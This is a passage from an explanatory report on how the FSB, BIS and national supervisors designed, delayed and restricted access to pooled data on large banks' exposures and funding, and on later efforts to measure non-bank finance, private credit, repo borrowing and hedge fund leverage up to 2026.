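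The supervisors wanted to see how exposed the banks were to one another and to shared counterparties. They also wanted to know whether banks could produce such figures quickly, because many had been unable to add up their own exposures during the crisis. At first the supervisors required daily reports, due within two working days. In April 2011 they switched to weekly reports, due within three working days, partly to give banks more time to check the data.

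The Senior Supervisors Group's *Progress Report on Counterparty Data* (2014) described disappointing results. In 2012, thirteen of the nineteen banks met the deadline, but only nine updated all seven of the most important figures as often as the supervisors wanted. Fourteen had trouble checking the data properly before sending them. The overall quality of the data declined that year, even though the banks now had more time. Two American banks sent worse data than before, mainly because of turnover in the teams that produced the reports.

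The share of banks that had automated at least four-fifths of their data feeds rose from 56 per cent in 2010 to 85 per cent by 2012. The supervisors also noticed that banks did better when their own supervisor treated the collection as a priority. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a common form needs someone with authority over the bank to keep asking about it.

### The 2011 consultation

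The FSB gave banks about a month to answer 31 questions. In many of them, it asked banks to score the cost of an item from 1 (little or no cost) to 5 (extremely costly) and explain the score. It planned to weigh the reported costs against the benefits before settling the form. The FSB (2012) received 28 responses: 11 from industry associations, 14 from individual institutions and 3 from other firms and private individuals. It published only the associations' comments, so outsiders cannot see what costs the individual banks reported.

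The scoring did not work well for the associations. The British Bankers' Association's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011) contains no scores, because the association's members had different data systems. The association answered nine of the questions only with "We are unable to answer this question at present." It said the FSB had not defined its terms precisely enough to estimate the effects. Wright (2011), in *IIF Comments on the FSB's Consultation Paper on Understanding Financial Linkages*, made the same complaint for the Institute of International Finance (IIF), whose members included every bank likely to have to report. Banks had no common method of calculating an exposure, so they could not estimate what the work would cost, and supervisors could not have compared the results.

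Another difficulty was that the FSB often asked about the cost of small additions, such as listing 60 counterparties instead of 50. The International Banking Federation replied that the workload was already heavy at 50 and that ten more would make no substantial difference. The British association likewise thought that using five maturity bands instead of three would make no difference. These answers suggest that much of the cost lay in building the system, and that trimming the lists would therefore save less than it appeared to.

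The associations objected most strongly to weekly reporting and the three-day deadline. The IBFed's *FSB Consultation on Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011) argued that a bank's largest exposures change too slowly to justify weekly reports. British banks had 20 days to complete their existing return on large exposures, and their association called three days unrealistic. But by 2012, most of the banks in the Top 20 collection were meeting a three-day deadline. The stronger objection was that banks would have less time to find errors, and the supervisors' own experience supported this.

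Banks also wanted to know what the data were for. The British association asked for a clear list of objectives, although the FSB had supplied its ten questions, and was "very uncomfortable" with unplanned requests for data. The International Banking Federation wanted a cost-benefit analysis of each item and a trial period before the full form took effect. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) joined the IIF in asking for an industry advisory group and an initial observation period. Several associations worried about who would see the data, and the authorities negotiated the rules on access separately.

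### The first reports and the funding lists

The FSB met the banks at a workshop in Basel in May 2012 and then began with the data that were easiest to obtain. The first stage started in March 2013, and the FSB (2013) announced it the following month. The Top 20 collection became a "Top 50". National authorities also began to pool the individual banks' figures behind the BIS's consolidated statistics, for which the BIS had previously received only national totals. The three-day deadline for the counterparty lists remained, with reports due weekly or monthly.

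The second stage was to add data on funding, which is harder to trace. A bank knows who has deposited money with it, but it may not know who now owns a bond it has issued. Under the 2013 draft, each bank would report the tradable debt it held that other G-SIBs had issued, and officials could then match holders to issuers. This method identifies a holder only if it is a reporting bank or an affiliate whose holdings a reporting bank can report.

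After a second workshop in October 2013, four trade associations wrote to the FSB: the IIF, GFMA, TCH (an American association of large banks) and FFI (the Finnish financial industry's federation). In their letter, *Financial Stability Board (FSB) Common Data Template Workshop* (2013), they said they wanted the funding list to start with no more than ten names. They also pointed out that in some countries a bank has no legal right to demand information from a fund it manages but does not own.

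The associations had noticed that the officials wanted both to analyse risks to the whole system and to make banks improve their internal data. They asked the FSB to drop the second aim, since bank regulators already had separate principles for it. This disagreement helps explain the argument over deadlines. A monthly report might be enough for studying how banks depend on one another, but a weekly report with a short deadline is a better test of whether a bank can add up its exposures in an emergency. The associations accepted that banks should be able to produce figures daily in a crisis, but they did not think this justified short deadlines in normal times.

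The reporting date caused a similar argument. Officials were considering figures for the last Wednesday of the period rather than the last day of the month. The associations guessed that this was partly because balances can jump at the end of a month, but they preferred the end of the month because banks already checked their figures then.

By Tracy's later account, each bank listed 40 sources of funding (twenty plus twenty) when funding reports began in 2015. The FSB had proposed 50, and the associations had wanted ten.

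### The trial and the third stage

The third stage was by far the most demanding. It was to break down each bank's assets and liabilities by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity. In their 2013 letter, the associations said a worked example from the FSB implied up to 7,000 spreadsheets per bank for one of the forms. They doubted that officials had decided how to use so much information. They asked for a trial before the form was final and for at least twelve months' notice, rather than the six that officials seemed to have in mind.

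In May 2014 the FSB announced the trial that banks had wanted, a "Quantitative Impact Analysis" to test the form and its instructions and find out what was hard to report. Splitting derivatives by several categories at once proved burdensome and, in the banks' view, added little, so the FSB removed these splits from the next draft, circulated in March 2015. It also cut the number of countries for which a bank had to give details to 35, and included a country only if the bank had at least $2 billion at stake there.

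After a third workshop that May, the IIF asked for further cuts. Schraa (2015), in *Comments on the revised Phase 3 template*, proposed starting with ten countries, leaving out guarantees and commitments, and allowing more time. He also listed terms that the instructions had left unclear. For example, it was unclear whether a government pension fund counted as part of the government or as a pension fund. It was also unclear which country an exposure belonged to if a Dutch bank's American subsidiary did business through a branch in London, and even the banks in the IIF's working group disagreed about this. If two banks answer such questions differently, adding up their reports gives a meaningless total.

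Some of the requests would have made the form less useful. The IIF wanted to merge the different kinds of non-bank financial firm into one category, because banks' systems did not separate them. Officials then could not have told whether banks' links to hedge funds were growing, which was one of the FSB's ten questions. In 2013, the associations had suggested that securities regulators collect these data from the funds themselves.

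The FSB revised the form again and decided in 2015 to go ahead. That December, the IIF (2015) said the FSB had dealt with many of the issues and made the form less complex, though the data requirements were still substantial. The IIF's remaining comments were mostly requests for clarification. By May 2016, the FSB had promised at least a year between the final guidelines and the first reports, as the associations had asked in 2013.

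The FSB gave up less on countries. The American version of the form, published in 2019, still had 35 countries and the $2 billion threshold. Schraa had estimated that the threshold would leave some banks with only seven to ten countries, so for those banks the difference from the IIF's proposal was small. The American form splits each country's figures by instrument and sector, with limited detail on maturity, which is close to the cheaper option of 2011. The published description does not mention splitting each country's figures by currency, so officials probably cannot use the form to find out how many dollars a country's companies have borrowed.

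### Planned and actual dates

The FSB called its 2011 timetable tentative, and each stage slipped further than the one before.

| Stage | Main new data | Date planned in 2011 | Date expected in June 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Exposures to the 50 largest counterparties | End of 2012 | Already running | Began in March 2013 |
| Second | Largest providers of funding | End of 2013 | Mid-2014 | Launched in 2014, with reports from 2015 |
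| Third | Detailed assets and liabilities | End of 2014 | Late 2015 | Approved in 2015; American reports from September 2019 |

The first stage was only about three months late because it relied on data that supervisors were already collecting. The third stage required banks to sort their business into categories that many of their systems did not contain. They were reluctant to build new systems while the definitions were still changing. Once the FSB had settled the form, each national authority also had to introduce it under its own procedures.

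In May 2016, Tracy expected the third-stage collection to begin in 2017. In July 2017, Tissot and Bese Goksu wrote that the data would arrive after 2017. The American authorities published their proposal in August 2018. They planned to start with the quarter ending in March 2019, but a banking association asked them to wait until December, or at least until September. The Federal Reserve Board's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2019) set the start at the quarter ending on 30 September 2019, almost five years after the FSB's original date and almost ten years after the G20 endorsed the recommendations. Other countries had their own procedures, so their banks may have started at different times.

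Eight American banks had to report. The Federal Reserve estimated that each would spend 1,000 hours setting up the system and 568 hours on each quarterly report. The quarterly reports would take 2,272 hours a year, or slightly more than one full-time employee per bank. The form was much smaller than the one the banks had objected to in 2013. The Federal Reserve sends the data to the International Data Hub at the BIS, according to the Federal Reserve Board's web page for the form, *FR 2510*.

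## Who may see the pooled bank data, 2013–2026

While the banks and the FSB argued about the form, the supervisors had to decide who could see the data. The FSB (2011) had warned that its plans raised difficult questions of confidentiality. Banks were worried too, and the GFMA and the IIF asked the FSB to consult on how officials would use and protect the data.

Most earlier international collections, including the BIS banking statistics, had avoided this problem by hiding the individual banks. Bank regulators tested new rules on figures from about 250 banks but usually circulated only anonymous or combined results. The supervisors in the Top 20 collection, which the hub took over, showed one another named exposures, though in a limited way.

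### From a bank to a report

Each bank's home supervisor, the authority in the country where the bank has its headquarters, collects the data for the hub. Suppose the three banks in the earlier example, with $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion at stake in one insurer, are Canadian, French and British. They hold the insurer's bonds, and the insurer is on all three lists of counterparties. The Canadian bank enters its $6 billion on the common form and sends the form to the Canadian supervisor, which forwards it to Basel through a secure channel.

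The hub's staff check that the data are accurate, complete and on time, and take up any problems with the supervisor, as Oung explained in 2013. They also have to recognise the insurer when banks report it under slightly different names. They do this with the Legal Entity Identifier, which gives each company one code worldwide, according to Deutsche Bundesbank, Eurostat and IMF's *Second Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2020). Once all three banks' figures carry the insurer's code, the staff can add them up and get the total of $21 billion.

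The staff then write standard reports on how the banks are linked to one another and to their main counterparties, and send them to the home supervisors. The Canadian supervisor now learns that French and British banks are exposed to the same insurer. To see the underlying figures as well, it has to request them and get consent, presumably from the supervisors who supplied them.

Supervisors were supposed to deliver the detailed quarterly figures within 50 days of the end of the quarter. According to the IMF and FSB, Canada was taking 60 days in 2018 and had no immediate plans to speed up. Participating countries were also supposed to work towards weekly data on counterparties. But Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, mentioned only monthly and quarterly datasets when he described the hub in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary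 Conference* (Hsu, 2023), so weekly reporting had probably not become the norm.

### The agreement between supervisors

The supervisors share data under a written agreement, a multilateral memorandum of understanding, which restricts who may see the data and what they may use it for. The agreement is also based on reciprocity, which normally means that an authority sees other countries' data only if it supplies its own.

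The Hub Governance Group, made up of senior officials from the participating supervisors, oversees the arrangement. Each jurisdiction has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The FSB and the IMF have no vote, although the G20 had asked them to get the data collected. The hub's staff act as the group's secretariat, and a separate technical group works on the quality of the data and the analysis. When collection began, the FSB said that the national authorities would take over maintaining the form it had designed.

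Before joining, the authorities assessed one another's confidentiality rules, because each would be giving foreign officials secrets about its own banks and any member could leak them. A Canadian supervisor would want to know, for example, whether a court or parliament abroad could force its counterpart to disclose a Canadian bank's positions. The authorities had agreed on criteria for this assessment by 2013. Tissot and Bese Goksu thought that the members also had to trust one another to apply the rules. Each institution with access had to set up internal controls on who could open the data.

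A leak could cause an insurer to run out of cash even if its business was sound. If traders learned that several large banks were cutting their exposure to the insurer, they might stop lending to it too.

### Three levels of access

The BIS currently describes the following rules.

| Who | What they receive | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Designated staff at the participating home supervisors | Confidential reports, including links between named institutions | Their authority has joined the agreement |
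| Designated staff at selected international financial institutions | Special reports "from time to time", with figures combined to protect confidentiality | All the participating supervisors approve |
| Everyone else | Nothing | No exceptions |

The last row includes the banks that supply the data. When a supervisor questions its own bank about the insurer, it can use what it has learned, but the bank never sees the pooled figures.

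The G20 endorsed the collection, but supervisors in twelve of its twenty members also had no access to the reports. In 2018 the IMF and FSB marked the targets for G-SIB data as not applicable to eleven of them, presumably because they were not home to any of the reporting banks. The twelfth, China, was not taking part. Some of these countries have a strong interest in the data, because foreign banks do a large share of the lending there. In 2009 some users asked for a view of foreign institutions, but the hub does not give these countries one, since it reports to the supervisors where a bank has its headquarters, not where it lends.

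Access differs even within the BIS. The hub's staff in Basel hold the named data, but Hsu listed the BIS, along with the IMF and the FSB, among the institutions that receive combined reports.

### Counterparties with no supervisor in the group

The insurer in the example never agreed to this arrangement. It does not report to the hub, and its name appears there only because three banks listed it. Its supervisor may not belong to the group, either because the insurer is in a country outside the agreement or because a different authority supervises insurers, as the individual states do in the United States.

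Bank supervisors in several countries can therefore know something important about the insurer that its own supervisor does not. The insurer's accounts show how much it has borrowed, but because its bonds change hands, the accounts may not show that three large banks hold $21 billion of them. The insurer's supervisor could tell it to keep more cash, whereas the bank supervisors can only ask their own banks to reduce their exposure. If they all do so at once, they could cause the run they feared. Canadian law may allow the Canadian supervisor to discuss the Canadian bank's $6 billion with the insurer's supervisor, but the rules forbid it to disclose the $21 billion total.

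Tissot and Bese Goksu listed these identifiable outsiders as one reason the data were hard to share. Another reason was that countries keep different things secret. In the United States, much of the institution-to-aggregate data that the hub held in 2017 was already public, while other countries had stricter rules. Because the hub's members decide unanimously, the strictest country can in effect set the terms for all.

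Combining banks' figures does not always hide what each bank reported. Suppose only two banks have lent to insurers in a small country, and a report gives the total as $900 million. Anyone who knows that one bank lent $300 million can work out that the other lent $600 million. Statisticians therefore often withhold a total unless at least three firms contribute to it. With only about thirty banks reporting to the hub, this rule would withhold totals for many narrow categories, including those where one or two banks hold nearly all the risk. *Update on the Data Gaps Initiative and the Outcome of the Workshop* (2017), from the Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics, suggested that authorities could count how many firms might report in a category instead of how many actually do. This would allow them to release more totals but would also make individual firms easier to identify.

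### Which banks report

In October 2023, Hsu counted 30 banks, from 11 jurisdictions, that contributed to "one or more" of the hub's datasets. Some may therefore have reported their largest counterparties but not their full balance sheets. They included 25 G-SIBs, more than 80 per cent of the world total, so at most six G-SIBs were missing. The other five banks mattered mainly to their own countries' financial systems.

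China, home to several G-SIBs, is the main jurisdiction known not to take part. The IMF and FSB gave no reason for its decision to stay out. In their closing report on the second phase, they said that third-stage reporting had begun in all "relevant" jurisdictions, which must mean those that take part.

A bank that does not report can still appear in the data through banks that do. If a British bank has a large deposit with a Chinese bank, the Chinese bank can appear on the British bank's list of counterparties. If the Chinese bank lends to the British bank, it can appear on the list of funding providers. But the data do not show its lending to companies, funds or other non-reporting banks, so supervisors cannot tell how much it would lose if one of those borrowers failed.

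### What the IMF and the FSB wanted

The IMF and the FSB had wanted the data so they could monitor the whole financial system, which is no national supervisor's job. Imène Rahmouni-Rousseau of the FSB's secretariat set out the plans at a conference in Basel. *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data for policy* (Rahmouni-Rousseau, 2014) lists four uses in monitoring financial stability and the data each would need.

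The FSB's committee on vulnerabilities would look for exposures that were growing unusually fast and for concentrations of risk. Officials would also check their shadow banking figures against banks' reported links to hedge funds and other non-banks. Institution-to-aggregate data would be enough for both. For their joint exercise on unlikely but damaging events, the IMF and the FSB wanted to work through scenarios and small stress tests, which would need both institution-to-aggregate and institution-to-institution data. Research on the network of large banks would need only institution-to-institution data.

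The FSB also hoped to use the data to make policy. Counterparties' names could help it find a bank or fund that was not on any official list but had close links to several G-SIBs. They could also show how much G-SIB debt other G-SIBs held, which matters when a government wants a failing bank's creditors to bear its losses.

The plan, however, was to give the international institutions only the institution-to-aggregate data. Home supervisors would have access from the first stage, central banks from the second, and the BIS, the FSB and the IMF from the third, which Tissot and Franchini (2015), in *DGI*, put in 2016. The plan itself therefore partly or wholly ruled out two of Rahmouni-Rousseau's four uses.

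In practice the restrictions went further. Institution-to-aggregate data still show a single bank's position, such as its total lending to hedge funds, but the special reports combine several banks and conceal which ones they are. The reports therefore lose most of their value for scenario analysis, because a total can hide the one bank in danger, as it can with leverage. Suppose five banks, each with $50 billion of capital, have lent hedge funds a total of $60 billion, and the funds repay nothing. If each bank lent $12 billion, all five survive, but if one lent $56 billion, that bank is insolvent.

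The IMF could not use its treaty powers to get around this, because Article VIII does not oblige members to disclose the affairs of individual companies.

By July 2017, according to Tissot and Bese Goksu, the Hub Governance Group had agreed in principle to give the international institutions some tailored reports and occasional help with policy work, but the two sides were still settling the practical details. That September, the IMF and FSB said that sharing granular data, meaning data detailed enough to risk identifying a firm, was one of the main difficulties of the second phase.

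By January 2020, according to the report by the Deutsche Bundesbank, Eurostat and IMF, the hub had found ways for other international bodies to use information derived from its data without seeing the data. In 2022, the IMF and FSB described the information as available to "limited groups of users, on a needed basis". In 2023, Hsu said that the BIS, the IMF and the FSB were receiving combined monitoring reports. That sounds more regular than the occasional special reports the BIS currently describes. In both accounts, the IMF and the FSB do not see data that identifies individual banks.

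The BIS's description includes supervisors and international institutions but has no separate category for central banks. Many central banks qualify because they supervise banks, but those that do not may never have received the access planned for them in 2014.

The delay in giving the IMF and the FSB access is weak evidence that supervisors were obstructing them, because that access depended on the third stage of the form, which was years late. The decision to hide the banks' identities is better evidence, because it has remained in place since the delay ended.

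### Trust in steps, and the veto

Tissot and Bese Goksu concluded from the project that data sharing builds trust step by step, and that each step has to succeed before anyone decides on the next. One of them worked at the IMF, which was still waiting for access to the data, so they had some reason to express patience publicly.

In the mid-2000s, large banks were buying highly rated securities, insuring them against default with a few specialised insurers and treating the small remaining profit as risk-free. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed this at about the same time, and someone at the New York Fed called the SEC to suggest they "trade notes". Together they made a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer, and the totals startled them. Hsu, who was then at the SEC, said the Senior Supervisors Group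 later modelled its pooling of large banks' exposures in several countries on this table. The number of reporting banks grew from nineteen in 2011 to thirty at the hub in 2023, and the hub also collected data on funding and balance sheets.

The supervisors shared more data over time, but mostly with one another. The Senior Supervisors Group had members from ten countries in 2014, and the hub had data from 11 jurisdictions in 2023. The two groups are not identical, but a decade of successful steps seems to have brought in few new countries.

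Some obstacles to data sharing have little to do with trust. Nearly ninety officials discussed the subject at a workshop in Frankfurt in early 2017. The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics reported that the barriers were legal, technical and financial as well as cultural. Officials may become less cautious as they get used to working together, but they still cannot share data if national law forbids it.

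Any one supervisor can also veto a report for the IMF, even one that contains only combined figures for all the reporting banks, and the IMF cannot appeal. If each of 11 supervisors independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a particular report, all 11 would approve it only about 31 per cent of the time. If eight votes were enough, the chance of approval would be about 98 per cent. Real supervisors discuss a report before they vote, so unanimous approval is probably more likely than this suggests.

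The argument for the veto is that supervisors might not have joined without it. A country that expected to be outvoted on sharing its banks' confidential data could refuse to send the data at all, and the other supervisors would then lose access too. As a compromise, a supervisor that objects could keep its own banks out of a report without blocking the rest. But the IMF might then work out the missing figures by comparing the incomplete total with an earlier full one.

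The Deutsche Bundesbank, Eurostat and IMF recommended that authorities sharing detailed data of any kind first identify a problem that only such data can help with, share no more than that problem requires, and expand to other purposes later. This caution is sensible for a known problem, such as two countries whose statistics disagree. It suits the hub less well, because officials also wanted to use the form to catch risks that nobody had foreseen, and an IMF economist who has to name a problem before seeing the data cannot use the data to discover one.

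A better option for the IMF may be to have the hub's staff do the analysis. Rahmouni-Rousseau had already suggested strengthening the hub's analytical capacity to make more use of the data without disclosing them. The IMF could describe a scenario, such as heavy losses at hedge funds, and the staff could use the data on named banks to report how many would become insolvent. The IMF would get an answer that the combined figures cannot give, and no bank's name would leave the hub. Under the present rules, however, every participating supervisor would still have to approve the report.

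## Data on non-bank finance, 2011–2026

The bank template was slow to arrive, but every bank that had to complete it already had a supervisor that could require it to do so. Many non-bank firms have no prudential supervisor, an authority that checks whether a firm can pay its debts. Hedge funds or their managers often report to securities regulators, which focus mainly on how markets work and how firms treat investors. A family office, which invests the money of one rich family, typically does not have to report its positions to any regulator, according to the FSB's July 2025 workplan on non-bank data (FSB, 2025).

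Recommendation 14 of 2009 had revived the idea of a template for large non-banks. But officials began with figures for whole countries, because they could not start by pooling returns they already held, as they did with the banks, and in many cases they would not have known which firms to ask.

### Starting from the total

The FSB has estimated the size of non-bank finance every year since 2011. Its main source is the sector balance sheets in countries' national accounts. In principle these include firms that no one supervises, so the FSB can start with a total and then narrow it down. National authorities add detail from supervisory returns and public sources.

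The exercise has two steps. First, the FSB adds up the financial assets of all financial institutions except banks, central banks and public financial institutions. It includes this many so that it does not miss new kinds of firms. Second, each country's authorities identify the firms whose activities create risks like those of a bank. They look for maturity mismatch, leverage, incomplete transfers of credit risk (where a firm has passed on a loan but may still bear some of the loss) and liquidity mismatch (where a firm promises to repay investors faster than it can sell its assets).

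A pension fund and a bond fund may own the same bonds, but the authorities normally leave the pension fund out of the second step because its members generally cannot withdraw their money until they retire. They keep the bond fund in because its investors can ask for their money back at short notice, and if enough of them do, the fund has to sell bonds quickly. The authorities classify firms by what they do rather than by their legal form, because legal forms differ between countries and new ones keep appearing.

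The latest edition, the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), covers 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90 per cent of world output. Non-banks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 per cent of all financial assets, compared with $191.3 trillion for banks. The second step reduced the non-bank total to $76.3 trillion, which the FSB calls the narrow measure.

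| Activity in the narrow measure | Typical firms | Assets at end of 2024 ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Managing funds that investors could rush to leave | Money market funds, bond funds, mixed funds | 58.1 |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance and leasing companies | 6.1 |
| Trading and dealing that depend on short-term funding | Broker-dealers | 4.9 |
| Insuring or guaranteeing credit | Credit and mortgage insurers | 0.1 |
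| Turning loans into securities | Securitisation vehicles | 5.3 |
| Not assigned to an activity | Various | 1.7 |

For the narrow measure, authorities classify each firm as if it had taken no precautions and faced no rules, so the total does not estimate how much money is in danger. A bond fund with plenty of cash, for example, counts in full. The FSB acknowledges that this approach may overstate the risk. The measure also leaves out firms that supervisors already oversee as part of a banking group, and these firms hold about 61 per cent of broker-dealers' assets.

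The growth figures also need careful interpretation. Non-bank assets grew by 9.4 per cent in 2024, twice as fast as banks' assets, a comparison the FSB put at the top of its report. But over the previous five years banks' assets had grown slightly faster, at 6.3 per cent a year against 5.9 per cent. Rising share prices accounted for more than 85 per cent of the growth in equity funds, and a rise in the price of a fund's shares does not mean the fund has borrowed or lent more. Bond funds grew mostly because investors put in new money, which is better evidence that lending was moving out of the banks.

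### The change of name

In its first monitoring exercise, in 2011, the FSB covered 11 jurisdictions and the euro area as a whole. It estimated that "shadow banking" had assets of about $60 trillion at the end of 2010. In October 2018 it replaced the term with "non-bank financial intermediation". It said it wanted to emphasise the forward-looking side of its work on making the sector resilient, and that the substance and coverage of its monitoring would not change.

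The old name, "shadow banking", suggested that the firms were hiding something, although many of them, such as money market funds, are regulated and publish their holdings. The new name, "non-bank financial intermediation", is more neutral but much broader, since it also covers insurers and pension funds. The FSB's $60 trillion figure excluded both, while its $256.8 trillion figure includes them and covers many more countries. Much of the more than fourfold increase comes from this wider coverage rather than from growth in the sector.

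### Private credit, leverage and offshore funds

The national accounts are weakest on private credit, the area that now worries officials most. Private credit is lending in which a company negotiates terms directly with one or a few non-bank lenders. For the 2025 edition, the FSB asked authorities how much private credit they could identify, and they found about $0.5 trillion. Estimates from commercial data were around $1.5–2.0 trillion, so the authorities had found a quarter to a third of that. The FSB (2025) described the limits of the regulatory data as "severe".

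Some countries sent no estimate, which explains part of the shortfall. The rest comes mainly from the lack of a common definition. A fund's return may list the loans it holds without showing whether the fund made them or bought them from a bank, and only the loans it made count as private credit. Some firms also both lend to companies and invest in company shares. Only eight jurisdictions, which did not include the United States or the United Kingdom, supplied estimates by type of firm, and they counted different things. Japan's estimate covered finance companies, Hong Kong's covered insurers and Canada's covered private credit funds. Commercial estimates are not a precise benchmark either, since the FSB's July workplan quoted a range of $2–3 trillion.

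Most private credit also falls outside the narrow measure. Investors in these funds usually cannot withdraw on demand, and the funds themselves tend to borrow little, so they do not much resemble banks. But the companies they lend to may be heavily in debt. The FSB notes that it designed the measure before private credit had grown large.

The data on leverage are also weak. The FSB calculates leverage for each type of firm as a whole, so the average can hide a few highly leveraged hedge funds, just as it can hide a weak bank. The calculation also omits borrowing that funds place in separate companies and leverage they obtain through derivatives. Only eight jurisdictions supplied the figures for hedge funds, compared with 25 for banks.

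Hedge funds are also concentrated in a few places. The exercise includes the Cayman Islands and would make little sense without them. Hedge fund assets grew 19.2 per cent worldwide in 2024, and Cayman funds accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase, even though their number fell. The FSB attributes this largely to funds investing more in master funds. In a common arrangement, several feeder funds collect investors' money and pass it to one master fund that does the trading, so some of the recorded growth may be the same money counted in both.

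The yearly figures also arrive late. The FSB published the totals for the end of 2024 in December 2025. In mid-November 2026, almost two years after the date they describe, those were still the newest totals on the data page for the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025). Figures this old are good enough to show that a sector is growing, but useless for deciding what to do about a particular fund on a bad day in the markets.

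### Collecting data on loans against securities

Collecting data on transactions is another way to observe firms that do not report. Hedge funds borrow much of their money through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. The bond serves as collateral, and the price difference is the interest. The lender pays a little less than the bond is worth, a margin of safety called a haircut.

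Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own and the haircut is 2 per cent. It can borrow $980 million and hold $1 billion of government bonds, which gives it leverage of 50. If lenders raise the haircut to 4 per cent, the fund's $20 million will support only $500 million of bonds, so it has to sell half its holdings even if the bonds have not lost any value. To anticipate such sales, officials need to know how much funds have borrowed, how soon they must repay and what haircuts their lenders require.

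The FSB's 2015 standards called for this kind of information on repos, securities lending, and the loans that brokers make to clients against their investments. National authorities were to submit monthly totals rather than individual transactions, broken down by features such as currency, maturity, haircut, collateral type, and the counterparty's sector and location. The collection was one of five recommendations on reporting and transparency, out of 18 that the FSB issued on these markets that year.

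The collection began in January 2019. By May 2025, according to the FSB's workplan, four of the FSB's 24 member countries and jurisdictions were reporting. Japan and Mexico reported on all the markets, and Australia and Canada reported on repos only. The United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area, which have some of the world's largest repo markets, were not among them, so the collection could not come close to a global total.

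The FSB said progress was slow because some authorities lacked the data or the computer systems to process them, while others faced legal limits related to confidentiality and data sharing. It also said the pandemic had added to the delay, and listed these data among the parts of the second phase that the pandemic had made especially difficult. But the European Union has required firms to report such transactions since 2020, so a lack of collected data cannot be the main difficulty there.

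The bank data had been hard to share because they identified individual firms. The securities financing data were national totals and should have been easier to share, yet after more than six years only four countries were sending any. In a February report on repo markets, the FSB (2026) again advised authorities to close data gaps and referred them to this collection. HedgeCo.Net's *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026) cites an FSB estimate that hedge funds borrow almost $3 trillion in cash through repos, equal to about a quarter of their assets.

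### The template for insurers

In the second phase of the initiative, the G20 asked the FSB to investigate a common data template for systemically important non-banks, starting with insurers. Insurers were a sensible choice because they have prudential supervisors and the FSB already had a list of nine that it considered systemically important, first published in 2013. A template might also have filled a gap in the bank data, which include an insurer only if banks list it as a counterparty.

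The FSB stopped updating the list after 2016, while the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets standards for the industry, worked on a different approach. Under the association's Holistic Framework, adopted in 2019, supervisors monitor risky activities across the whole insurance sector as well as at individual insurers. The reasoning was that many medium-sized insurers doing the same risky thing could do as much damage as one very large insurer. The FSB abandoned the list in December 2022 and affirmed in 2025 that it would use the association's framework.

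The insurer template seems to have lapsed along with the list of systemically important insurers. The bank template had started from the list of G-SIBs, and after 2016 there was no current equivalent for insurers. None of the fourteen recommendations of the third phase calls for an insurer template. Insurance supervisors collect data from several dozen large insurers for their own yearly monitoring, but they do not pool insurers' named counterparties with those of the banks. Pooling them was the main attraction of a common template.

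### The task force and its test case

In 2025 the FSB set up the Nonbank Data Task Force, a small group of senior officials under Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB. The FSB's workplan sorts the data problems into four kinds. Authorities may not receive the data, as with family offices. The data they receive may be too poor to rely on, for instance because trade records lack the codes that identify firms. They may have good data but lack the staff or methods to analyse them. Or another authority may have the data but be unable to share them.

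The task force considered several subjects, and the FSB shortlisted two: private finance and leveraged trading in core financial markets. The FSB then narrowed the trading topic to government bonds and made that the test case. In a typical strategy, the basis trade, a fund buys government bonds and sells futures, which are contracts to deliver such bonds later at a price fixed now. The fund aims to earn the small difference between the two prices and borrows heavily to make the profit worthwhile. Funds that had to unwind leveraged positions quickly had already worsened disruptions in the American and British government bond markets.

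The FSB wanted a subject that mattered to financial stability, was narrow enough to manage, involved all four kinds of problem and had enough data for the analysis to make progress. This is a reasonable way to choose a first project, but it makes that project easier than most of those that would follow. Success with hedge funds, many of which already file reports, would not show that officials could do the same for family offices or private credit.

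Even the hedge fund data have large gaps. Funds mostly report quarterly, often with a long delay and without details such as the currency of their positions. Officials can get more up-to-date information from trade repositories, which store records of derivatives and securities financing. But repositories record trades, while a fund's report shows its holdings on a single day, and analysts have trouble combining the two. Countries also have no common way to measure the leverage in a particular strategy. If one authority counts only the money a fund has borrowed and another includes its futures, they will report different leverage for the same fund.

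The task force planned to review members' existing practices and then agree on a framework for analysing the risk, before working on better data and data sharing. Officials had no such framework in 2009, so they drew up most of their list from experience. The new framework has to accommodate members' different methods and still produce comparable figures, and these aims are in tension.

G20 finance ministers and central bank governors discussed non-banks when they met in October 2025. The *Chair's Summary* (2025) records that members emphasised the value of "more granular and standardised data collection" when discussing how non-banks affect money flowing into and out of emerging and developing economies. In a separate passage, members supported the FSB's work on non-bank data and said they were encouraged by the Data Gaps Initiative's work on it. Neither passage commits a government to collect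 anything or gives a date.

The FSB had promised a report on the test case by mid-2026. At a meeting on 1 June, its members heard an update from the task force and discussed monitoring, public disclosure and cooperation with authorities in offshore centres (FSB, 2026). The report did not appear on time. In November, Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets*, relaying a Bloomberg report, attributed the delay to inconsistent definitions, limited data and legal restrictions on sharing data across borders. These were among the problems the FSB had set out to study. The FSB was by then preparing a public consultation on how to measure funds' leverage, which would probably run into 2027.

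The members met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November and discussed whether to put such measures out for consultation. They also discussed the direction of non-bank work over the next few years, including data gaps and information sharing between supervisors, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). Non-banks are among the FSB's priorities for 2027.

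### Reaching unregulated firms through their banks

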